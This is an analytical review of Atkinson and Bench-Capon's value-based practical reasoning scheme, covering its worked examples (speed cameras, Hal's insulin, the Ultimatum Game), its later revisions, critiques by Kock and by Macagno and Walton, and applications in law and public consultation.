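In the handbook chapter, Atkinson and Bench-Capon work by hand through a VAF from the road-safety model of Wyner and colleagues. The model's agents are the government, motorists and Nature. At the start, many motorists speed, too many people die on the roads, and the government respects privacy. The government can install cameras, educate motorists or do nothing. Its values are life, compliance with speed limits, freedom and budget.

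The printed model is inconsistent about which states two of the joint actions lead to. If cameras go up and nothing else changes, the transition table leads back to the initial state, where the government respects privacy, even though the same table lists the cameras as reducing freedom. If motorists slow down but deaths do not fall, the table and the text give different states, and in the text's state deaths have fallen. The arguments below use the sensible readings, in which cameras always intrude on privacy and deaths fall only when Nature reduces accidents.

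| Label | Argument | Value | Attackers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PR1 | Install cameras, so that deaths fall | life | NPR1, PR4, PR5, Ob1, Ob2 |
| PR2 | Install cameras, so that motorists obey the limits | compliance | NPR1, PR4, PR5, Ob1 |
| PR3 | Install cameras, which help the budget if motorists keep speeding | budget | NPR1, Ob3 |
| PR4 | Educate motorists, so that deaths fall | life | NPR2, PR1, PR2 |
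| PR5 | Educate motorists, so that they obey the limits | compliance | NPR2, PR1, PR2, Ob1 |
| NPR1 | Don't install cameras, because they intrude on privacy | freedom | none |
| NPR2 | Don't educate motorists, because it costs money | budget | none |
| Ob1 | Motorists may not slow down | truth | the opposite assumption |
| Ob2 | Slower driving may not reduce deaths | truth | the opposite assumption |
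| Ob3 | Motorists may slow down | truth | the opposite assumption |

The three objections come from CQ17, the question about what other agents will do. The agent has to settle them with evidence before considering values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume that motorists will slow down and that this will save lives. These assumptions answer Ob1 and Ob2, but Ob3 stands and defeats the budget argument for cameras.

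The remaining outcomes depend on how the audience ranks the values. An argument for cameras survives NPR1 if the audience ranks its value above freedom, and one for education survives NPR2 if its value is ranked above budget. The next table compares the chapter's outcomes with those that follow from its own rules.

| Motorists | Ranking | Outcome in the chapter | Outcome by the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
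| slow down | budget, life, freedom, compliance | cameras, to save lives | the same |
| slow down | budget, freedom, life, compliance | nothing | the same |
| slow down | freedom, budget, life, compliance | education | nothing |
| slow down | life above both freedom and budget | education, by an extra rule | a tie between cameras and education |
| keep speeding | budget, life, freedom, compliance | cameras, for the budget | the same |

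The third row is a mistake. An audience that ranks budget above life cannot accept education as a way of saving lives, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon rejected education for this reason under the first ranking. Their outcome would follow if life and budget swapped places, making the order freedom, life, budget, compliance.

In the fourth row's tie, PR1 and PR4 attack each other and have the same value, so they form the kind of cycle that the uniqueness result excludes. Half of the 24 possible rankings, those that put life or compliance first, end in a tie between cameras and education. Of the other 12, four favour cameras, four favour education, and four favour doing nothing.

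Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest breaking the tie by choosing education, because the government then does not have to override the objection about privacy. But choosing education overrides the objection about cost. Their reason therefore favours education only for an audience that cares more about freedom than about budget, and the VAF has no rule for making this comparison.

The list of attacks also omits those between PR3 and PR4, although cameras and education are alternatives. If motorists keep speeding and the audience ranks life first, then budget, freedom and compliance, it accepts both arguments, even though the government can take only one of the two actions. If the modeller adds the missing attacks, the argument for education defeats the one for cameras because life outranks budget.

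### Predicting what others will do

The speed-camera example relies on evidence for how motorists will behave. In *Automating Argumentation for Deliberation in Cases of Conflict of Interest* (2006), Chorley, Bench-Capon and McBurney tried to work out what the other agent will do from that agent's own reasons. Their Java program reasons about a well-known ethical dilemma. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and urgently needs some to stay alive. The shops are shut, but Carla, who is also diabetic, has a supply in her house, which Hal does not have permission to enter.

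The model records whether each person has insulin and money, how healthy they are, and whether the shops are open, which gives 256 states for the pair. From a description of the problem, the program works out the transitions that can follow from the initial state, labels them with the values they promote or demote, and generates the arguments for and against each action. It then takes the arguments in order, starting with the one that promotes the agent's most important value, and tests each with three critical questions:

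- Could the action lead to a state that the agent wants to avoid?
- Could the other agent fail to play its part?
- Will everything that can follow leave the agent worse off than before?

If no argument for acting survives, the program searches for the least damaging action. When both agents are selfish, Hal ranks his own life first, his own wealth second and Carla's life third. His argument for taking the insulin then meets no objection, so he takes it. The program generated and tested arguments automatically, but people still had to choose what the model should represent and how each agent ranks its values.

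The program uses Carla's ranking to resolve doubts about her behaviour. If she has a stronger reason to play her part than to refuse, Hal can rely on her. This works because the program has both agents' rankings, whereas Hal would have to guess Carla's. Atkinson and Bench-Capon later called the treatment of others' actions a "significant problem" with their method, because it required assumptions about other agents' beliefs and values that were hard to justify.

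Their solution is to argue for the agent's own action and consider every joint action that could include it. The agent gives each value a weight relative to its most important one. The utility u(j) of a joint action j is then the weighted sum of what it promotes, minus the weighted sum of what it demotes. If the joint action the agent hopes for is j₀, with probability p, and the worst alternative is j_w, the expected utility of the agent's action is at least

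p × u(j₀) + (1 − p) × u(j_w).

Atkinson and Bench-Capon illustrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Atkinson and Bench-Capon measure gains and losses relative to 1, the least a player can get by defecting.

| What the player values | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth | Better choice |
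| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| own money | 2 or −1 | 4 or 0 | defect |
| own money, and the other's at half weight | 3 or 1 | 3.5 or 0 | cooperate if p is below about 0.67 |
| the same, and avoiding guilt at full weight | 3 or 1 | 2.5 or 0 | cooperate |

In each pair, the first figure applies if the other player cooperates and the second if the other defects. The first and third players can choose without knowing anything about their opponent. The second player still needs an estimate of p, so the method reduces the need for assumptions about others but doesn't remove it. It also gives this player the odd advice to cooperate with someone who will probably defect, because by cooperating with a defector the player loses 1 while the defector gains 4, which this player counts as 2.

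The weights are a change from Atkinson and Bench-Capon's earlier approach. In *Value-Based Arguments in the Dictator Game* (2008), they saw it as an advantage that their approach needed no utilities or weights, so that preferences could emerge from the reasoning. The later agents need weights before they start reasoning, although a critic can object that a weight is too high or that a value is missing.

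### The Ultimatum Game

Atkinson and Bench-Capon used experiments on the Ultimatum Game to compare their agents with people. One player, the proposer, receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another, the responder. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. If both players cared only about money, the proposer would offer as little as possible and the responder would accept.

People do not play like this. Atkinson and Bench-Capon cite one report in which most proposers offered 40–50% and about half of responders rejected offers below 30%. In an analysis of 37 papers, Oosterbeek and colleagues found that proposers offered 40% on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. Henrich and colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries and found average offers ranging from 26% to 58%. *Economic man in cross-cultural perspective*, a longer account of that project,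 reports that the self-interest model failed in every society studied.

The Liverpool model, first published in 2012, lets the players value equality, generosity and each player's contentment with the outcome as well as money. A responder who gets an insulting offer accepts it if she ranks her money above her contentment, and otherwise rejects it to punish the proposer. A responder who ranks equality above both players' money will refuse even an offer of more than half. The Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea have rejected such offers.

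Henrich and colleagues explained the differences between societies by how much people cooperate in their work and trade in markets. In *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others* (2016), Atkinson and Bench-Capon turned this explanation into three sets of weights and calculated the best offer for each.

| Way of life | Weights | Best offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cooperative work | generosity 1, own money 0.3 | half |
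| market exchange | responder's contentment 1, own money 0.3 | half |
| neither | own money 1 | less than 40% |

They called these results preliminary. In a 2018 article, Atkinson and Bench-Capon used profiles for the same three ways of life to predict rejections as well as offers, and reported that the predictions came very close to what Henrich and colleagues had observed.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Henrich and colleagues had published their results long before, and the profiles come from their explanation of those results. It shows that weighted values can express the explanation, but the profiles were not an independent prediction. The 2016 version was also a crude test, because two of its three profiles recommend the same offer.

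Atkinson and Bench-Capon's calculation of the best offer also has a problem, because it compares offers at the same probability of acceptance. In the Ultimatum Game, unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, the responder sees the other player's choice before deciding, so the probability can depend on the offer. Suppose responders accept half of all 20% offers and nine in ten 40% offers. A proposer with £100 who cares only about money can then expect to keep £40 from the lower offer and £54 from the higher one. Low offers make sense among the Machiguenga, one of the groups that neither trade much nor work together outside the family. More than three quarters of their offers were below 30%, and responders refused only one. To explain those offers, the model would have to include how rarely the Machiguenga refuse.

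In 2016, Atkinson and Bench-Capon proposed a better test, in which researchers first find out people's values, for example with a questionnaire, then have them play the game and see whether their values predict what they do.

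## What are its limits, and how have other researchers received it?

In the formal scheme of 2007, an agent judges an action by the state it leads to, usually only one step ahead. People often act for other reasons. Someone may walk round the block to enjoy the sunshine, or book a ticket today to go to the theatre tomorrow. The scheme cannot express either reason, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon later revised it to include both.

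### Actions done for their own sake

In *Action-State Semantics for Practical Reasoning* (2009), Bench-Capon and Atkinson identified two faults in their own model. First, the labelling function δ takes only states as input, so an activity can't promote a value in itself. Second, the proponent has to name one exact current state and one exact resulting state, but she may not know every fact about the present, and critics can object to details of the result that don't matter to her argument.

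Their example is a man waiting on a station platform with no train in sight. He can read a novel (which promotes enjoyment), read a student's draft thesis (duty), or get a drink at a distant buffet (refreshment) and risk missing the train. If the train still hasn't come after he has read for a while, he is in the same state whichever he read. To distinguish the two reading options with δ, a modeller has to add propositions such as "he has read chapter 1 of the novel", and the number of states grows quickly.

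The solution came from Charles Hamblin's 1987 work on imperatives, which Chris Reed and Timothy Norman had formalised. A person can order someone to bring about a state or to perform an action, so Hamblin gave states and actions equal status. In the 2009 model, a history alternates between states and joint actions, each with a time, and actions can differ in length. Both the actions and the states they lead to can promote values. This allows a shorter version of the scheme: in circumstances R, the agent should perform A, which will promote V. The man can argue for reading the novel without saying whether the train will have arrived by the time he stops.

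To reason further into the future, Bench-Capon and Atkinson revived Walton's necessary-condition scheme. They worried that a sufficient-condition version would justify irrelevant actions, since an agent can often do something pointless first and still reach the goal. In the new version, an action has support if every future that realises the goal and promotes the value begins with that action.

This test is very strict. If the theatregoer can book either online or by telephone, neither action is necessary, so she has no argument for either. One of the paper's examples also fails the test. The man supposedly has an argument for going to the buffet immediately, because he may lose the chance when the train arrives. But he could read first and still go if the train is late, so not every future that gets him a drink begins with a trip to the buffet. The paper's looser version requires only that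 he go at some time, which gives him no reason to hurry.

### Looking beyond the next move

In *Taking the Long View* (2014), Atkinson and Bench-Capon dropped the necessity test. They kept δ and added a second function, ε, which records the values that a joint action promotes or demotes in itself. For example, Tom and Dick end up with fish whichever of them goes fishing, but if Tom enjoys fishing and Dick doesn't, only Tom's going promotes pleasure.

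They then listed the ways in which a move can affect a proposition φ that the agent wants to be true.

| The move | Truth of φ | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| maintains φ | true before and after | for |
| removes φ | true before, false after | against |
| achieves φ | false before, true after | for |
| avoids φ | false before and after | against |
| ensures φ | open before, always true from then on | for |
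| prevents φ | open before, always false from then on | against |
| enables φ | false before and after, true one step later | for |
| risks losing φ | true before and after, false one step later | against |

Apart from values promoted by the action itself, the 2007 version covered only removing and achieving.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon illustrate the difference with a chess player who can force a draw by repeating moves. The player could instead make a safe move that keeps the draw available, or an adventurous one that unbalances the position.

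| Option | Judged by the next state | Judged one step further |
| --- | --- | --- |
| repeat | saves time | a draw |
| safe move | costs time | a win if the opponent errs, otherwise the draw is still available |
| adventure | exciting, but costs time | a win, or a defeat with regret at having passed up the draw |

A player who looks only at the next state has no reason to make the safe move. If the player looks one step further, they can see that the move offers a chance of winning at no risk, so it is worth trying for anyone who values the satisfaction of winning above time.

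The adventurous move is harder to assess. It may lead to a win or a defeat, so there is one argument for it and one against. Both appeal to the same value, satisfaction, so a ranking of values can't decide between them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon say that the choice also depends on how confident the player is, but the arguments contain no probabilities. They suggest ranking arguments by the type of reason as well, so that an inevitable loss would count for more than a risk, and leave the details to future work.

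The 2014 paper also replaces the single scheme with a tree of smaller ones. The main argument's premises are that certain facts hold, that the agent can perform the action, and that some joint action that includes it promotes the value. Each premise has its own supporting argument. The facts must hold in every state the agent might be in, so the agent no longer has to know exactly which state it is in. The old scheme becomes a special case, in which the action achieves φ and the proponent describes the current state completely.

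Atkinson and Bench-Capon admit that requiring only "some joint action" is weak. By that standard, buying a lottery ticket promotes wealth. They respond by asking more of the critic. A critic who objects that another agent could spoil the result must argue, from that agent's own values, that it should. This is reasonable when the other agent is a railway company. But Nature, the agent that represents chance, has no values to argue from, so a critic could not object that the lottery ticket will probably lose.

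Another limit is that goals can only be simple propositions. The authors addressed this in separate work, and *Taking the Long View* says only that the key idea was to define goals intensionally, by a condition on the model's basic propositions.

### Prohibitions that no preference can override

If morality is one value among others, an agent can rank money above it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon considered preventing this with an undercutter, an objection that denies that an argument's premises give any reason for its conclusion. An agent cannot reject an undercutter by appealing to its ranking of values.

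In the dilemma about Hal, the diabetic who needs Carla's insulin, the undercutter could be a moral prohibition on entering someone's house without permission. Hal's argument would then fail no matter how highly he ranked his life. To restore it, he would have to defeat the prohibition, perhaps by arguing that it does not apply in an emergency.

The authors doubted whether overriding preferences in this way is "always (or even if it is ever) desirable", and suggested it only for cases where some obligations really are inviolable. Another difficulty is that people may disagree about whether emergencies are an exception because they rank life and property differently, so the dispute about values would return as a dispute about the scope of the rule. In a 2017 article that Atkinson and Bench-Capon cite in their handbook chapter, Bench-Capon and Sanjay Modgil used value-based reasoning to explain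 how norms emerge, and to justify breaking norms as well as following them.

### Good reasons on both sides

Atkinson and Bench-Capon took from Walton the idea that practical reasoning is presumptive, which the rhetoric scholar Christian Kock disputed in *Is Practical Reasoning Presumptive?* (2007). Kock compares Walton's model to a toggle switch, in which an argument turns a conclusion on and a successful critical question turns it off. But almost every proposal has some disadvantage or interferes with another goal, so at least one of Walton's questions will nearly always succeed. If we applied the model literally, we would first accept every action that has a benefit and then reject nearly all of them.

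Kock's main example is the debate about adopting the euro. Supporters said that travellers would no longer have to change money. This was true and relevant, but few people would have thought it settled the matter. An opponent didn't have to rebut it and could just say that national identity mattered more. A business traveller could reasonably give the supporters' argument more weight than someone who rarely went abroad. Kock concludes that arguments about action have degrees of strength, which can legitimately differ from person to person.

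*Dialectical Obligations in Political Debate* (Kock, 2007), a second article from the same year, adds that the losing reasons remain good ones after the decision. If a country goes to war to remove a tyrant, the deaths are still a reason against the war. Kock thinks the switch model encourages politicians to deny every point their opponents make. He wants them to concede the good ones and explain why they find their own reasons stronger.

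Kock does not discuss the Liverpool scheme, but value orders answer much of his objection. A critic who shows that an action demotes another value (CQ9) doesn't automatically defeat the argument for it, because the result depends on how the audience ranks the two values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon also distinguish a defeated argument from an "ineffective" one, which is undefeated but which the audience does not act on. An audience that installs speed cameras because it ranks life above freedom still accepts the privacy argument, as a drawback it has to acknowledge. Atkinson and Bench-Capon criticise a method by Leila Amgoud and Srdjan Vesic for losing this distinction.

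However, the distinction protects only objections to the chosen action, not reasons for a rejected one. Suppose the government ranks its budget above life and decides against educating motorists. The argument that education would save lives is then defeated, and the handbook procedure removes it from the graph. But education would still have saved lives, so by Kock's standard this reason is as good as the one about privacy. The 2014 tree could avoid this problem, because an objection based on another value attacks the conclusion that the agent should act and leaves intact the premise that the action would promote life.

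Rankings also cannot express degrees of strength. If life ranks above freedom, the smallest gain in safety outweighs any loss of privacy, and several lower-ranked reasons can never together outweigh a higher-ranked one. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that δ and ε could return numbers instead of signs, and their later agents do add up weighted values. Kock would probably accept such weights as a record of how one person compares values, but he would not accept them as a way to settle the question for everyone, because he thinks values have no common unit of measurement.

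The two sides differ more clearly about agreement. Kock says that consensus is not a reasonable aim even in theory, since people can share values and still rank them differently. Atkinson and Bench-Capon write that a persuader has to find arguments that succeed on the other person's ranking or, if there are none, first try to change that ranking. In deliberation, where neither party can dictate the ranking, they want the parties to look for one that everyone can accept. Modgil's extended argumentation frameworks let the parties argue about the ranking by treating a preference, such as "life matters more than freedom", as an argument itself. This argument can cancel one argument's attack on another by attacking that attack, and other arguments can attack it in turn.

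### Breaking the scheme into parts

Walton himself later assessed the scheme with Fabrizio Macagno. Macagno and Walton (2018), in *Practical Reasoning Arguments*, credit the Liverpool work with pointing out that people can support the same proposal for different values, which the basic means-to-a-goal scheme ignores. They also have three complaints:

- The scheme lists premises and a conclusion but no inference that connects them. It is unclear whether the reasoner starts with an action and evaluates its consequences, or starts with a goal and looks for the best means.
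- It does not explain how a goal promotes a value.
- Its sixteen questions have no order of priority. They are good for attacking an argument but awkward for assessing one.

Macagno and Walton base these complaints on the verbal version of the scheme. The formal version partly answers the first, because it states exactly when an action leads to a state and when that transition promotes a value. The second complaint stands, because the formal version doesn't require the goal to be what promotes the value. On the third, Atkinson and Bench-Capon had already sorted the questions into three stages in 2007, and in 2014 they linked objections to particular premises.

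Macagno and Walton's alternative also divides the reasoning into smaller schemes, at three levels. The top level contains an argument for acting because the action serves a goal, has good consequences or follows a rule. Arguments at the middle level evaluate the action or its results, and those at the lowest level classify the situation, for example as a case of "stability".

Macagno and Walton apply this to a 2015 dispute between Vladimir Putin and Barack Obama. Putin wanted to cooperate with the Syrian government and portrayed President Assad as a force for stability. Macagno and Walton reconstruct an unstated step in his argument, that keeping terrorists and opponents under control counts as stability. Obama replied that Assad's killing of peaceful protesters had created the conditions that Islamic State exploited, which makes Assad a cause of instability. They also attribute to Obama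 an unstated ranking that places justice and permanent stability above the control of terrorism.

In the Liverpool model, Obama could use CQ4 to deny that supporting Assad promotes stability. But the model would record only a plus or a minus for stability, not the two definitions behind the disagreement. Macagno and Walton's diagrams show those definitions but, unlike a VAF, offer no procedure for calculating which arguments an audience should accept. The approaches could be combined by using arguments about classification to defend or dispute the labels in an AATS+V.

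### Desires and whole plans

Bench-Capon and Atkinson discuss two of the argumentation systems that other researchers built on the belief-desire-intention model. Iyad Rahwan and Leila Amgoud's 2006 system uses Dung's graphs to find a consistent set of desires and then consistent plans for achieving them. The strength of an argument depends on the worth of the desire and the cost of the resources. A 2008 system by Amgoud, Devred and Lagasquie-Schiex looks for sets of desires that are justified and achievable, but does not use preferences to choose between the sets.

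Bench-Capon and Atkinson object that both systems focus on states and treat actions as little more than steps between them. The 2008 system describes a plan by its starting state, its end state and the desire it satisfies. The man on the platform can read the novel, read the thesis, or go to the buffet and back, and still be there when the train arrives. If a plan is only a start and an end, these are all the same plan. The criticism is fair, although the desire might distinguish some of them. The rival systems also had the advantage of working with plans, when the 2007 scheme could consider only a single move.

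Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022), in *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, apply values to whole plans. They use a modal logic in which □ₐp means that p is true after action a. A plan is a sequence of actions that achieves the agent's goal, and the agent checks which values each plan promotes or demotes along the way. In their example, a robot that has to buy medicine for its user ranks safety first, its own good condition second and privacy third.

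| Route to the pharmacy | Promotes | Demotes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| through the neighbour's garden | nothing | privacy |
| by the normal way, crossing the road away from the crosswalk | privacy | safety |
| by the normal way, crossing safely, then through water | privacy, safety | good condition |

Each value the plan promotes gives the robot an argument for the plan, and each value the plan demotes gives it an argument against. The robot takes the third route because it ranks safety above its own condition.

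The attacks in this system are mutual, so the safety argument defeats the objection about getting wet. That objection then disappears from the accepted set, which is the loss of information that Atkinson and Bench-Capon criticised in Amgoud and Vesic's method. The system also has a more practical problem because it does not count reaching the goal as promoting a value. If the garden were the only route, the robot would have no argument for taking it and would choose no plan, so the user would go without medicine because of the robot's lowest-ranked value. The model also has only one agent, and Luo and colleagues leave the actions of others to future work.

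### Law and public consultation

Atkinson, Bench-Capon and their collaborators have produced many of the applications themselves, especially in law. Donald Berman and Carole Hafner argued in 1993 that when precedents support both sides, a court should choose the argument that better serves the law's purposes. Bench-Capon, Atkinson and Alison Chorley developed this idea in 2005 with a value-based argumentation framework for disputes over wild animals. Atkinson and Bench-Capon reproduce the framework's arguments and values in the handbook chapter.

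In *Pierson v Post* (1805), Post was hunting a fox with hounds when Pierson intercepted it, killed it and took it. One argument was that pursuit alone does not give a hunter possession, because that rule keeps the law clear. The opposing argument was that a reasonable prospect of capture is enough, because that rule encourages a useful activity. The two arguments attack each other, and the court preferred clarity.

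In *Young v Hitchens* (1844), Young had almost closed his net around some fish when a rival went through the gap and caught them. Young could argue that this was unfair competition, but the court held that regulating competition was not its job. According to Atkinson and Bench-Capon, a court that ranked economic activity above limits on its own role would have decided for Young. They see it as a strength of the method that the outcome depends on how a court ranks values, because courts in different periods and jurisdictions can decide similar cases differently.

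These reconstructions explain decisions that were already known, and a different ranking of values would have explained the opposite result. They therefore do not show that the method can predict what a court will do. An earlier model by Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor is a better basis for a test, because it derives value preferences from precedents and then applies them to new cases.

In public consultation, the scheme helps people say exactly what they disagree with. PARMENIDES, a program that Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney described in 2006, presents a government policy as an instance of the scheme. Members of the public then respond to relevant critical questions. One person may dispute the facts, another may doubt that the policy will work, and a third may reject the values behind it. A later program, the Structured Consultation Tool, also lets people make their own proposals and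 can automatically generate critical questions that challenge those proposals.

PARMENIDES leaves out the questions about how the model was built, so the public has less say over what the model includes. This matters because there is no agreed list of values. Researchers have tried the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values and Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, but Atkinson and Bench-Capon find that such general accounts often suit a particular problem badly. Modellers still tend to choose a new set of values for each problem. The handbook chapter says that value-based argumentation has "proved effective" in public consultation, but doesn't report how many people used either program or whether their answers changed a policy.
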